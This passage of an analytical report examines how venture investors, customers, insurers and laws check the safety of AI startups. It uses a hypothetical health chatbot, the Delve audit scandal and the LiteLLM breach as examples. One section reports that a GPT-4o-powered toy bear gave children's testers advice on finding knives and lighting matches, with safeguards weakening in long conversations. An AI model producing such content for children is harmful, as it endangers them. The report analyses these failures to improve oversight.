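The same three organisations that ran the survey released another tool at the end of 2025. Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025) describes it as a set of questions suited to a company's sector and stage. The questions are meant to reveal the company's strengths, blind spots and growing hidden problems, and how its choice of data and suppliers affects its reliability and its users' trust. The tool doesn't produce a score, and Reframe Venture told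 investors to use it to work out which questions matter rather than send it to founders as a form.

One strength at Tansy might be that a clinician has checked every reference page. To look for blind spots, the investor could ask which users the founders worry about most and see whether they mention children or people with eating disorders. A hidden problem might be that only one engineer understands the instructions given to the model, or that the company deletes conversations after a day. To learn about suppliers, the investor could ask what happened the last time the model changed and who noticed.

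The tool emphasizes dependence on one supplier. Investors care about this because they don't want a company to collapse when its supplier doubles the price, but reducing it doesn't always improve safety. If Tansy can swap models in an afternoon, it is less dependent on its supplier but also more likely to swap without repeating its tests.

Both tools depend on the investor to ask good follow-up questions. UT Ventures' *AI Company Due Diligence Framework* (2026), from the University of Tennessee, instead gives investors a ready-made list of almost 80 questions. Several are questions a safety reviewer would want to ask Tansy: what its real error rate is and how it measures it, how long it takes to notice a failure, whether it keeps logs of errors and corrections, and whether it has asked the American medical regulator if its software counts as a medical device. The framework also lists as a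 warning sign any claim to have "solved" the problem of models making things up.

UT Ventures suggests that investors hold a 15-minute call before going through the full list, with three questions about an unscripted demo, the profit margin and the biggest customers. A startup could pass that call without anyone mentioning safety, but the investor chooses what to type in the demo and could use it to test safety, for example by typing "my chest hurts".

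### What a reviewer could verify in a week

Answers to such questions are useful only if the investor can check them. One of Nate's investors asked the right question, about how often humans had to step in, and allegedly got a false answer. UT Ventures recommends asking for server logs or records of calls to the model. Tansy's supplier bills it monthly, so if the founders claim 80,000 chatbot replies a month and the bill covers 20,000, they should explain the difference.

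Suppose an investor sends an engineer to Tansy for a week, with a clinician available for ten hours. The engineer would have a test copy of the product, an ordinary account under a name the founders don't know, and permission to read the company's records.

| Check | What it could show by Friday |
|---|---|
| Look at the dates on the test files | Whether the team tested before each release or last weekend |
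| Send 150 new emergency messages and have the clinician mark the replies | If none fail, the failure rate on such messages is probably below 2% |
| Put ten dangerous conversations into the test copy | Whether the monitoring notices them |
| Ask an engineer to turn off dosage answers | Whether the switch exists and how long it takes |
| Ask for a list of users who saw a certain reference page | Whether Tansy could warn people after a mistake |
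| Compare the advertising with the evidence | Whether "clinically validated" is true |

Ten planted conversations are enough to identify really bad monitoring. A system that catches 80% of dangerous conversations has an 88% chance of flagging at least seven of the ten, while one that catches 30% has about a 1% chance.

A week is too short to find rare harms, since that could take 30,000 ordinary conversations. The engineer also could not see how the chatbot handles a user who declines slowly over two months, or what the supplier's next update will do. The founders would be on their best behaviour, and no reviewer can test whether they would turn off a popular feature three weeks before their Series A.

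At $200 an hour for the engineer and $150 for the clinician, the week would cost $9,500. The cost per completed deal depends on when the review happens. According to Gompers and colleagues, early-stage investors start formal due diligence on 4.6 companies for each one they fund, but offer only 1.5 term sheets. Reviewing every company at the start of due diligence would cost about $44,000 per completed deal, and waiting until after the term sheet would cut this to about $14,000. A fund investing $3 million would recover the $14,000 if the review reduced its chance of losing the whole investment by half a percentage point.

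The fee seems low, so the main obstacle is probably the delay. A week is short compared with the 73 days that early-stage deals used to take, but an investor who waits that long could lose the deal if a rival is ready to sign immediately.

### The case for light checks at seed

Many seed-stage companies have no finished product to test. A team of four with some slides and a half-built prototype can raise a round with no revenue, and the product it eventually sells may differ from the one in the slides. If Tansy's founders decide after six months to make scheduling software for clinics, a review of their chatbot's medical answers will have been wasted. Even if they keep the chatbot, the model underneath it will probably have changed. It is therefore reasonable for investors to concentrate on the founders, since they are the part of the company most likely to still be there in two years.

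Extra checks also take up the founders' time. If five investors each want ten hours of answers about safety, a five-person company loses more than one person's working week, perhaps from the same engineer who would have written the tests. Four of the five investors may then decide not to invest.

Fu and Taylor's results also give investors some financial reason to check less. Deals with less due diligence had more variable returns, but in most of their analyses the average return was no different. Many funds can accept that variability because a few big successes pay for everything else in a venture portfolio. More checking still has some value because it helps investors put more money into better companies. Fu and Taylor estimate that doubling the hours spent on due diligence adds value worth about 6% of the amount invested, or $180,000 on Tansy's $3 million. The estimate comes from a simple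 model, and other assumptions push it close to 20%. But if the fund expected to make $1.5 million on Tansy on average, the $180,000 gain would disappear once the extra hours raised the chance of losing the deal by 12 percentage points.

I find this convincing for companies with no users, but much less so for a company like Tansy, whose chatbot already answers the public. The level of risk depends on who is using the product, and the funding round is a poor guide to that. Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network, takes a similar middle position on social and environmental standards generally. It says investors should fit their expectations to a company's stage but also use the chance to instil good practice early.

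Investors can also take 15 minutes to ask any founders how their product could seriously hurt someone and what they would do that evening if it did. Founders with no product can still answer, and those who have never considered the question will be easy to spot. Asking may prompt founders to think about harms, since the Finnish teams that Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed had mostly not done so until someone asked. Investors could use the same meeting to settle whether the company will store users' conversations and build an off switch, which are easier to include at the start than to add later.

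The week-long review could then wait until the product has, say, 1,000 users. But by then the seed investors have usually paid, and the founders no longer need their approval.

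## Do customers, model suppliers, insurers and the law fill the gap?

Founders who have closed a seed round still depend on people who could ask for safety work. They need businesses to buy the product and a supplier to keep providing the model, they may need an insurer to cover damage, and courts and regulators can penalize them. Much of this pressure concerns data security, and much of the rest comes only after someone has been hurt.

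### What business customers ask for

Suppose a chain of clinics wants to offer Tansy's chatbot to its patients. It will send Tansy a long security questionnaire about passwords, backups and subcontractors, and will probably ask for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on whether the company's safeguards for customers' data are suitable and working. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, the report can cover security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", which is roughly whether a system handles information completely and correctly. A Type I report covers the design of the safeguards on a single date, while a Type II report covers how they worked over several months.

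A SOC report is an opinion that only a licensed accountant can sign, though people often call it a certificate. It should give as much assurance as an audit of a company's accounts, according to Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*.

McKenzie's *Delve into compliance theatre* gives an example of a proper check. A company says it recovers the laptops of people who leave. The auditor asks how many have left, is told 117, picks nine of them from the list and asks what happened to each laptop. If 12 of the 117 laptops were missing, a random sample of nine would have about a 64% chance of including at least one missing laptop. The company can't easily prepare for this because it doesn't choose the sample.

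But the auditor does not check what the chatbot tells patients, so Tansy could receive a clean report while its chatbot tells people with chest pain to rest. Processing integrity is the closest category, but Tansy decides whether to include it, and the auditor would judge the system against objectives that Tansy had set. If the clinics want to know about the answers, they have to ask separately, or they could run the 150-message emergency test themselves for about $750.

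Even tiny startups get asked for SOC 2 reports because, McKenzie explains, a large company tells its auditor that all its vendors have them. It therefore asks every vendor for a report, and those vendors ask their own vendors. Purchasing software now sends many of these requests automatically. McKenzie's own small company received one recently and had no report to send. A startup may first be asked for a report over a $15,000 pilot with another startup, and it then looks for someone who can supply one quickly and cheaply. Waiting three months for a Type II report would use up a sixth of Tansy's runway.

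Customers may be starting to care about more than security. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' pledges to slow AI development have made more people alert to its risks. A worried customer could ask for test results or put off buying.

### Delve and the ten-hour audit

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar dropped out of MIT in 2023 and founded Delve, which sold software for passing SOC 2 and similar reviews. They went through Y Combinator in the winter of 2024. According to bsykes's *The Delve Scandal*, they raised a $3 million seed round from General Catalyst, FundersClub and Soma Capital in January 2025, when they had 100 customers. Six months later, Insight Partners led a $32 million Series A that valued Delve at $300 million. The round was more than twice the median for a software Series A in Walker's 2026 figures, and the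 valuation was almost four times the median.

Delve's main selling point was speed. Its sales text on the AWS marketplace promised AI agents that would collect evidence automatically and a report that would help customers "close enterprise deals". Most of what we know about the sales calls comes from *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), written by an anonymous former client. According to this account, Delve said a customer could be compliant after ten hours of work instead of hundreds. It lowered its price from $15,000 to $13,000, and then to $6,000 when the client mentioned a competitor. For that price it added a second standard, ISO 27001, and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a company's systems, and it gave the client 24 hours to sign.

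Even if the whole $6,000 went to testing, it would pay for 200 hours at only $30 an hour. DeepDelver says the client never got the test, and that Delve told them an automated scan was enough.

DeepDelver also says that the platform supplied ready-made policies, risk assessments and minutes of board meetings that never took place, and that clients only had to click "accept". Clients could publish a web page listing their security measures before doing any work. DeepDelver's company knew the policies were inaccurate and adopted them anyway, because nobody had time to rewrite them. Some buyers never opened the resulting report. Others asked for details, and the company lost several deals because it couldn't answer honestly. DeepDelver writes that "we kept our mouths shut" when Delve's software filled in a buyer's questionnaire with false answers.

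This admission makes DeepDelver more believable on some points, but it also gives the writer a reason to put most of the blame on Delve. By this account, both companies were rushing to close sales, and the report was supposed to protect the customers of Delve's client rather than either company.

### What the leaked drafts contained

In late December 2025, hundreds of Delve's clients learned by email that anyone could open a spreadsheet with links to their confidential draft reports. Kaushik, the chief executive, wrote to clients that human error had exposed the spreadsheet, but that the email's claims about the audits were false and their reports remained valid. People at several client companies shared what they knew, and DeepDelver published the results in March 2026. The leak contained 494 draft SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type II.

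| What the drafts contained | How many |
|---|---|
| The same odd sentence about security software | 493 of 494 |
| No security incidents in the period | 259 of 259 Type II |
| No significant changes in key people's roles | 259 of 259 Type II |
| No customers who left | 259 of 259 Type II |

The first row proves little, because companies that buy the same software may well describe their safeguards in the same words. The other rows are much harder to explain. If each startup had a 90% chance of getting through three months without a significant change in anyone's role, which seems generous, the chance that all 259 would do so is about one in 700 billion. The absence of security incidents is less surprising, because if each company had a 99% chance of avoiding one, all 259 would do so about 7% of the time. But the sentence reporting this was missing the same word in every draft.

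Some drafts contained the auditor's tests and conclusions before the client had described its company, so the auditor could not have tested the client's safeguards.

Delve rejected the allegations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* said that Delve does not issue reports, that customers can choose their own auditors, that standard frameworks naturally produce similar wording, and that Delve's minutes and policies were templates for customers to edit. It also said that Delve had more than 1,700 customers and that attacks were to be expected in such a competitive industry.

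The best point in Delve's favour is that the leaked files were drafts. Delve says the customer edits a draft, then licensed auditors independently test the safeguards and issue the final report. If the auditors did this and rewrote the conclusions, the final reports could still be sound. Comparing a few dozen of them with their drafts would settle much of the question. DeepDelver alleges that auditors just signed what Delve had written, and that more than 99% of clients in the previous six months had gone through two audit firms. McKenzie finds the allegations credible, though he discloses that his podcast has carried advertisements for Vanta, a competitor of Delve.

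### Who acted, and over what

Customers reacted first. Inc. reports that Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x announced they were moving from Delve to rival platforms. Scape, another customer, assured its users in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its safeguards existed and worked independently of Delve. That may be true, but users with a SOC 2 report aren't supposed to have to rely on the company's own assurances.

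At the end of March, DeepDelver published a second article, which accused Delve of copying software from Sim.ai, another Y Combinator company and a paying Delve customer. Around April 3, Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. Captain Compliance, which sells privacy software and promotes one of Delve's rivals, quotes a leaked message in *The Delve Scandal* (2026). In it, Garry Tan reportedly told founders that Y Combinator had asked Delve to leave because "the founders in our community have to trust each other". Kocalar described the departure as "parting ways". According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), Kaushik and Kocalar also released a video calling the articles "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower".

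If the leaked message is genuine, Y Combinator, Delve's accelerator, acted over a breach of trust among founders. The message does not mention the patients and other people whose data Delve's customers held. Y Combinator may have had other reasons that Tan left out, but Delve's exit came two weeks after the audit allegations and only days after the allegation about Sim.ai.

About six weeks before DeepDelver's first article, the Journal of Accountancy quoted an auditor who said that any five reports from some firms would be identical except for the client's logo. The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, has since told the accountants who review other firms' work to look for this. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, reviewers who suspect a problem may compare about five of a firm's reports, and identical risk assessments and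 tests will probably count as a breach of professional standards. AICPA staff planned to begin contacting reviewers early about firms that do SOC 2 work from June 1, 2026.

This check is sensible and takes little effort, but it applies to the accounting firm, not to the software company that writes the drafts. Customers can make a similar check. Workplace Privacy Report, a law blog, suggests treating "zero incidents" across many companies as a reason to ask questions. A clinic that buys from ten startups could compare their reports in an afternoon.

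Makers of compliance software reply that their tools have made the reports affordable for small companies. They have a point, since software that reads a company's settings directly provides better evidence than a screenshot and costs less. Tansy should not have to spend months on spreadsheets to document basic controls such as laptop passwords.

### A break-in further down the chain

Days after DeepDelver's first article, attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free tool that many companies use to connect their software to AI models. LiteLLM is maintained by BerriAI, another Y Combinator startup, which had obtained its SOC 2 report through Delve. According to ComplianceHub, the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but thousands of systems downloaded them automatically.

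One victim was Mercor, a startup that hires experts to produce training data for AI labs. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor had confirmed a major breach. A hacking group said it had taken about four terabytes of data, including recorded interviews and passport images. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to its experts on June 25, traced the incident to LiteLLM.

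People whose data Mercor held have sued. In one class action, filed in Texas, the plaintiffs name Mercor, BerriAI and Delve as defendants and claim that Delve's reports gave LiteLLM users false confidence. The allegations are unproven, and Mercor was not a Delve customer. Nobody has shown that a genuine audit would have stopped the attack. An honest auditor might have checked a sample of laptops and never looked at how BerriAI protected the account it used to publish new versions of LiteLLM. BerriAI has since left Delve and said it would get a new report through Vanta.

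Mercor's customers put more immediate pressure on it. Meta paused all its work with the company indefinitely, though only after the data had been taken. A startup that sells to a few large businesses can lose a big part of its revenue in a day, which gives it a stronger reason to take security seriously than any report does.

A business that relied on a bad report may also be liable, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). If courts agree, buyers will have a reason to read the reports they collect.

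### Model suppliers and the teddy bear

Model suppliers are better placed than customers to demand safe behaviour, because their usage rules cover what the model does and they can cut off a product that uses it. OpenAI cut off FoloToy, a Singapore company that sold a $99 talking teddy bear called Kumma.

In November 2025 PIRG, an American consumer group, published tests of several AI toys. FoloToy's Kumma, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, told the testers where to find knives and matches and how to light a match, and discussed sexual practices in detail. The testers found that the toys' safeguards weakened in longer conversations. FoloToy stopped selling its toys and announced a safety audit. OpenAI told PIRG that it had suspended FoloToy for breaking OpenAI's policies.

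Kumma was back on sale before the end of the month. FoloToy said it had spent a week on review, testing and stronger safeguards. Futurism reported that customers could now choose OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to run the bear, so OpenAI had evidently restored access.

A week is long enough to fix obvious faults but not to show that a toy is safe in long conversations. Five testers who each spent 40 hours talking to the bear could hold 200 hour-long conversations. Even if none of those went wrong, the true failure rate could still be about 1.5%. At that rate, if 1,000 children each had one long conversation a day, about 15 of those conversations would go wrong every day. FoloToy could have run many more conversations automatically, but it published no results that would let a parent judge the toy's safety.

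OpenAI acted quickly after PIRG published its findings. But it had been processing the bear's conversations all along, and the problem came to light only when the consumer group tested a few toys. An automated monitor may have no indication that a conversation comes from a toy, and a question about matches looks harmless if an adult is asking.

Model suppliers could find out more about the products that use their models. A supplier that spent two hours a year trying out each of the 10,000 consumer products that used its models most would need 20,000 hours, or about ten full-time staff. Two hours would often be enough to learn that a product was a toy for small children or claimed to be a therapist, though it would not reveal rare harms.

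A supplier also earns money from the products it polices, and a startup that loses access can often move to another supplier or download an open-weight model. The threat of losing access is therefore strongest against a company whose product depends on one model. Shops have similar power over the products they sell, as the app stores did over Character.AI. A shop knows that children will use a talking bear, and could ask to see test results before stocking it.

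### Will insurers make startups test?

Some insurers are withdrawing from AI risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms, to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. For some other kinds of policy, the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that would apply to almost any use of AI. A startup that buys the cheapest policy to satisfy a customer's contract might not notice such an exclusion until it makes a claim.

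Other companies sell insurance that depends on product tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in July 2025 with a $15 million seed round and a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, which covers security, privacy, safety, reliability, accountability and wider harm to society. Unlike SOC 2, the standard requires outside testers to check the product's behaviour at least every three months, including for harmful answers and made-up facts. An independent auditor also checks the company's procedures. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, obtained insurance tied to the standard in early 2026.

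This is much closer to what Tansy's users need. Quarterly testing would still miss a supplier's bad update for up to three months, so Tansy would want its nightly tests as well. Unlike a company selling quick reports, an insurer that pays claims has a reason to make sure the tests are real. That incentive is weaker if AIUC passes most of the risk to other insurers. AIUC is also a venture-backed startup that needs customers, so it will face some of the temptations Delve faced.

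Insurers also have less reason to reward testing when the policy limit is low. The $200,000 programme of tests in the earlier example cut Tansy's yearly risk of a disaster by 1.5 percentage points. If Tansy's policy pays at most $1 million, the tests reduce the insurer's expected payouts by only $15,000 a year, so the insurer can't offer a discount large enough to persuade Tansy to run them. The policy limit would have to reach $13.3 million for the saving to cover the cost of the tests. This is the same break-even point as for Tansy's own assets. For two months of an engineer's work, which costs $40,000 and reduces the risk by the same amount, the limit would have to be only about $2.7 million. The insurer could refuse to cover an untested product, but Tansy could then go without insurance or find a less demanding insurer.

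Insurance therefore works best when someone other than the startup insists on a large policy. A hospital might do this, but people who download a free app won't.

### Laws that stop at large developers

The best-known American laws on AI safety do not apply to companies like Tansy. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same revenue threshold and requires incident reports within 72 hours.

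There are good reasons for these limits. SB 53 is about events such as an AI-assisted attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and a wrong dosage table in a health chatbot isn't that kind of risk. Compliance also takes a much larger share of a small company's money. A duty that costs $200,000 takes 6.7% of Tansy's seed round, but 0.04% of a year's revenue at a company that earns $500 million. If Tansy had to meet several such duties before launch, it might never launch, and the people it meant to serve would use a general chatbot instead.

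But the thresholds are based on the developer rather than the harm its product can do. Tansy has five employees, and its product can give the same dangerous advice as one from a company of 5,000, though to fewer people.

### Laws that follow the product

California's SB 243 applies to companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. The law has been in force since January 2026 and does not exempt small companies. An operator must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, refer users at risk to a crisis service, and publish the details. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. From July 2027, it must also report its number of crisis referrals to the state each year. People harmed by a violation can sue for their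 actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The initial work looks affordable. If it took an engineer a month, at the $20,000 assumed for Tansy, it would cost about 0.7% of the seed round. However, the law requires a procedure but sets no maximum failure rate. A company whose suicide detector misses half of all cases could satisfy much of the law on paper, though the annual reports may prompt questions. The rules for minors apply only when the operator knows a user's age, which gives companies an incentive not to find out.

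The definition also leaves gaps. Tansy's chatbot answers questions about symptoms, so it may not count as a companion, even if lonely users talk to it every night. It would come closer to the definition if Tansy gave it a name, a personality and a memory, which a founder might do to improve retention.

Consumer protection law applies to companies of any size and reaches almost every product through its advertising. DoNotPay, a startup that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that it had never tested whether its answers were as good as a lawyer's. The same reasoning applies to the claim "clinically validated" on Tansy's website. States are now using consumer law against a much larger company. Robinson (2026), in *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety*, describes lawsuits announced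 in November 2026 over claims that the Grok chatbot's safeguards worked. At the time of those claims, the chatbot was allegedly producing sexualized images of children and non-consenting adults. Virginia's case rests entirely on misrepresentation and concealment, while Oregon also alleges that some design choices were unconscionable.

A startup can reduce the risk of a case like Virginia's by promising less, without making its product any safer. If the court accepts Oregon's theory, liability would be harder to avoid.

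Private lawsuits are another possible deterrent, but settlements can be small when the harm is spread over many people. ComplianceHub cites a Cornerstone Research survey that found data breach settlements typically came to $1 to $5 per person. For the more than 40,000 people in one of the proposed classes against Mercor, that would be roughly $40,000 to $200,000, compared with the $350 million Mercor raised in October 2025. A settlement could be much larger because passports and recorded interviews are more sensitive than most stolen data, and damages for a death could be larger still.

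### What the EU asks of small firms

Companies' duties under the European Union's AI Act depend mostly on the product. Since August 2026, any company whose chatbot talks to people in the EU has had to make sure they know it is a machine, unless that is obvious. Heavier duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including managing risks, keeping logs, arranging human oversight and checking accuracy. Tansy's chatbot could be high-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, or if it decides how urgently emergency patients need care. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 postpone these duties until December 2027 for most stand-alone systems, and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

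Small firms must still meet the duties, but they get help. They can use simpler forms for their technical documentation, pay lower assessment fees, and get priority access to "sandboxes", where they can try a product under a regulator's supervision.

Small and medium-sized firms also face lower fines. For most breaches, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small or medium-sized one. A startup with €1 million in turnover would pay at most €30,000. Read literally, the limit for a company with no turnover is zero, even if it holds a lot of venture capital. Regulators can still order a dangerous system off the market, which a founder about to raise a Series A would fear far more than the fine.

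The EU has also rewritten its rules on defective products so that they clearly cover software, including AI. The new rules apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. They don't exempt startups, but they don't require them to buy insurance either, so the judgment-proof problem remains.

### Products that nobody checks

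The table shows what a small company selling each product in the United States would probably face *before* anyone is hurt. Advertising law applies to all of these companies, and any of them can be sued.

| Product | Business customers | Model supplier | Insurer | Rules for this kind of product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract-drafting tool for large firms, rented model | SOC 2 report, questionnaire, perhaps a trial | Usage rules | Cover, if the contract requires it | Few |
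| Health chatbot bought by clinics, rented model | The same, perhaps with medical tests | Usage rules, professional review | Cover, if the contract requires it | Medical device rules, if they apply |
| Talking toy, rented model | Whatever shops ask for | Rules on minors | Optional | Toy safety and child privacy rules |
| Companion app, downloaded model | None | Licence terms, no monitoring | Optional | SB 243 in California |
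| Free health chatbot, downloaded model | None | Licence terms, no monitoring | Optional | Medical device rules, if they apply |

The chatbot in the last row is the worst covered. If it gives only what its makers call general information, it may avoid the medical device rules. It has no business customer to send its makers a questionnaire, and no supplier can see its conversations. The founders probably won't buy much insurance if nobody requires it. So a user, a journalist or a group like PIRG would have to notice the problem.

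Some products in that position, such as a free app that writes birthday poems on a downloaded model, don't need more checks. But the amount of outside checking depends largely on who pays for a product and who hosts its model, and only loosely on how badly the product could hurt someone. Tansy could move from the second row to the last row if it dropped its clinic customers to grow faster with the public and downloaded a model to save on fees. Both decisions might look sensible to a founder who is short of cash.

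## What safety conditions could investors attach, and would they work?

An investor who wants an outside test of Tansy's chatbot once it has 1,000 users has to arrange this before paying, while the founders still need the money. The investor can do so by making the test a condition of the investment contract. So far, investors have mostly signed voluntary pledges instead, which commit them to much less.

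### The pledge of November 2023

In November 2023, 35 investment firms signed a set of AI commitments for startups and their investors. The commitments came from Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL), a nonprofit co-founded by Hemant Taneja of the venture firm General Catalyst. An RIL adviser told Fortune (2023) that early-stage companies lack the trust and safety teams that large companies have.

The five commitments were to get the whole organisation behind responsible AI, be transparent, forecast risks and benefits, audit and test products for safety, and keep improving. The 35 firms promised to encourage their portfolio companies to follow RIL's more detailed protocol and to consider it in due diligence, according to Inc. Arabia. Signatories included General Catalyst, Insight Partners, Lux Capital and Mayfield.

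Nobody could enforce the pledge. RIL's director, Gaurab Bansal, expected founders to check that their investors were following through "and vice versa", according to InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups*. But founders and investors both tend to gain from a fast launch, so neither has much reason to report the other.

The pledge was partly an attempt to head off government rules, according to Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing*. The signatories also had a commercial argument. Shahin Farshchi of Lux Capital told Axios that his firm wanted AI to be widely adopted, and that people would adopt it only if they felt comfortable with it.

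Marc Andreessen, whose firm had led Character.AI's Series A eight months earlier, reposted the announcement with the words "Absolutely not", according to Government Technology. Others on social media called the signatories a list of investors to avoid raising money from. Ben's Bites' *Responsible Innovation Lab* argued that the vague definitions and limiting approach to testing were the more serious problem. The complaint about vagueness seems fair, since a firm could "audit and test" a chatbot with ten messages or with 30,000.

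By February 2024, more than 100 venture funds and other organisations had signed the Responsible Innovation Labs (RIL) commitment, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The firm expected signatories to start asking startups for detailed testing plans, but there is little evidence on whether they did. Amnesty International reviewed 12 large investors a month after the launch and found that three had a public commitment to responsible technology. At least two of the 12, General Catalyst and Insight Partners, had just signed RIL's. The later resources that RIL lists in its newsletter, up to mid-2025, do not include a report on whether signatories kept the commitment.

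Signing the pledge did not stop General Catalyst and Insight Partners from later funding Delve, the company accused of supplying ready-made evidence for security audits. Delve denies the accusations, and a careful investor might have missed the problem.

Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security*, signed by a second group of 21 investors, goes a little further. The signatories say they will ensure that companies test their software thoroughly before and after a customer installs it, though companies can choose their own methods. The commitments apply to new investments that a signatory leads, and signatories may write them into the contract where appropriate. Much of the document is about national security, and one signatory is the NATO Innovation Fund, which invests public money from allied governments.

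### From a promise to a payment

Investors could ask Tansy for any of the following terms, from weakest to strongest.

| Term | What Tansy would agree to | What happens if Tansy doesn't do it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy promise | Adopt a safety policy and review it every year | An awkward board meeting |
| Information right | Tell the investor about any serious harm within seven days | A breach of contract, if the investor finds out |
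| Covenant | Run agreed tests before each release and keep the dated results | Time to put it right, then possibly a lawsuit |
| Safety director | Let one board member switch off a dangerous feature until the board meets | The director can take the company to court or resign |
| Staged money | Pass an outside test | The investor keeps part of the money |

Policy promises have been in some term sheets for years. In 2017 the venture firm Obvious Ventures published a term sheet that added "values" to the usual subjects of economics and control (Joaquin, 2017, *Introducing the World Positive Term Sheet*). Airtree, another venture firm, asks companies to interview at least one woman or member of an underrepresented group for every open executive position. This is more useful than a general promise to value diversity, because anyone can check whether the interview took place. Similarly, a promise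 to send the chatbot 150 emergency messages before each release would be easier to check than a promise to "take safety seriously".

Investors also ask for warranties, which are promises that certain facts about the company are true. If one is false, the company has to fix the problem or pay. The American and British venture capital associations have both added AI warranties to their model contracts, according to *AI, Risk, and Reps* (2026), a guide from Orrick, a law firm that helped write the British version. The American version mostly covers whether the company uses generative AI lawfully and still owns what it makes with it, so Tansy could satisfy it while its chatbot told people with chest pain to rest.

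The British version addresses safety much more directly. It covers inaccurate and biased results, harm, and whether the company has policies for using AI ethically. But no company could truthfully promise that its medical chatbot will never be inaccurate, so Tansy would have to disclose the faults it knows about. Prompting such disclosures is one purpose of the warranties. Founders can also negotiate to limit some promises to what the company is "aware" of, which Orrick takes to include what they should know. Otherwise, founders could reduce their legal risk by not testing their product.

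An American Bar Association task force makes a broader criticism of one-sided promises, which is that they give companies a reason to hide problems. Its proposed alternative, in Business Law Today's *Draft Model Clauses for Responsible Investing*, makes the investor share the work. The clauses deal with human rights and environmental harm, so an investor would have to adapt them for a chatbot, but most of the pieces are there:

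- The company tells the investor about an actual or suspected harm within seven days and says what it is doing about it.
- It writes a plan to compensate the people affected and prevent a repeat.
- If it breaks its obligations, it gets a period to put things right before the investor can use legal remedies.
- The investor helps to pay for prevention, up to an agreed percentage of the investment.

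For Tansy, a 2% limit would be $60,000. That would cover the $46,000 first set of safety tests and leave $14,000 for someone outside the company to check the result.

The seven-day rule takes little effort to follow, but Tansy can only report harm that it notices. In the earlier example of a bad update, a company that relied on complaints would wait more than three months for the first one. Under the draft, the investor also has no general duty to pass on what it learns, so users might hear nothing.

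A covenant to test before each release deals with this better, since it doesn't depend on anyone complaining. It need not slow the company down much if the tests run automatically overnight. But it is hard to enforce when the founders skip the tests. An investor who sues Tansy is suing a company it partly owns, probably just before other investors decide whether to fund it, so most investors would overlook a missed test.

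A board member can act sooner. Dotan and Pandian, writing for the investor network PRI, suggest that investors with enough influence should put AI ethics measures on the board's agenda. But a seat alone achieves little. An a16z partner sat on Character.AI's board, and a safety director on a three-person board can be outvoted two to one every time. Giving that director the power to switch off a feature until the board meets would be more useful than a vote, because the other directors would have to decide openly to turn it back on.

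### Holding back $600,000

Suppose Tansy's investor agrees to the $3 million round but pays only $2.4 million at signing. An outside agent holds the other $600,000 in escrow until the chatbot passes a test, which takes place in month six or when the chatbot reaches 1,000 users, whichever comes first.

Public funders already attach safety conditions to their money. In the US, federally funded medical research can't involve human subjects until an ethics board has approved it. Founders could avoid an investor's conditions more easily than researchers can avoid this rule, because founders can often find another investor.

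The tester writes 300 emergency messages that Tansy has never seen and sends them through an ordinary account. A clinician marks the replies, and Tansy passes if no more than three replies are dangerous. The tester works 40 hours at $200 an hour and the clinician works 30 hours at $150 an hour, so the test costs $12,500, or 0.4% of the round.

Tansy and the investor name the tester in the contract. The investor pays the fee whatever the result, so the tester doesn't lose money by failing the product. The tester should decide whether the product passes, because an investor who had lost interest in Tansy could call any result a failure, or demand more shares for the same $600,000. For the same reason, the contract should fix the share price at signing.

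The next table gives the chance of passing for products of different quality. The last column assumes that Tansy gets a second attempt with new messages but fixes nothing in between.

| Share of emergencies the chatbot really mishandles | Passes first time | Passes within two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 93% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 65% | 88% |
| 2% | 15% | 27% |
| 4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

In the earlier examples, Tansy's chatbot mishandled 2% of emergencies, so it would probably fail. If the $46,000 of safety work cut this to 0.5%, the chance of passing the first time would rise by 79 percentage points. About $470,000 of expected funding would therefore depend on work that costs a tenth as much. The founders would gain less than this because Tansy sells shares for the money, but few five-person companies could easily replace the money. The threat of a lawsuit gave Tansy a far weaker reason to test.

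A chatbot that mishandles 2% of emergencies would have a 55% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, even with no improvements. Tansy should therefore get one repeat, and only after it has told the tester what it changed.

If Tansy spends at its usual rate and earns nothing, its cash would look like this:

| Result | Cash afterwards | Runway left |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in month 6 | $2 million | 12 months |
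| Fails in month 6 | $1.4 million | 8.4 months |
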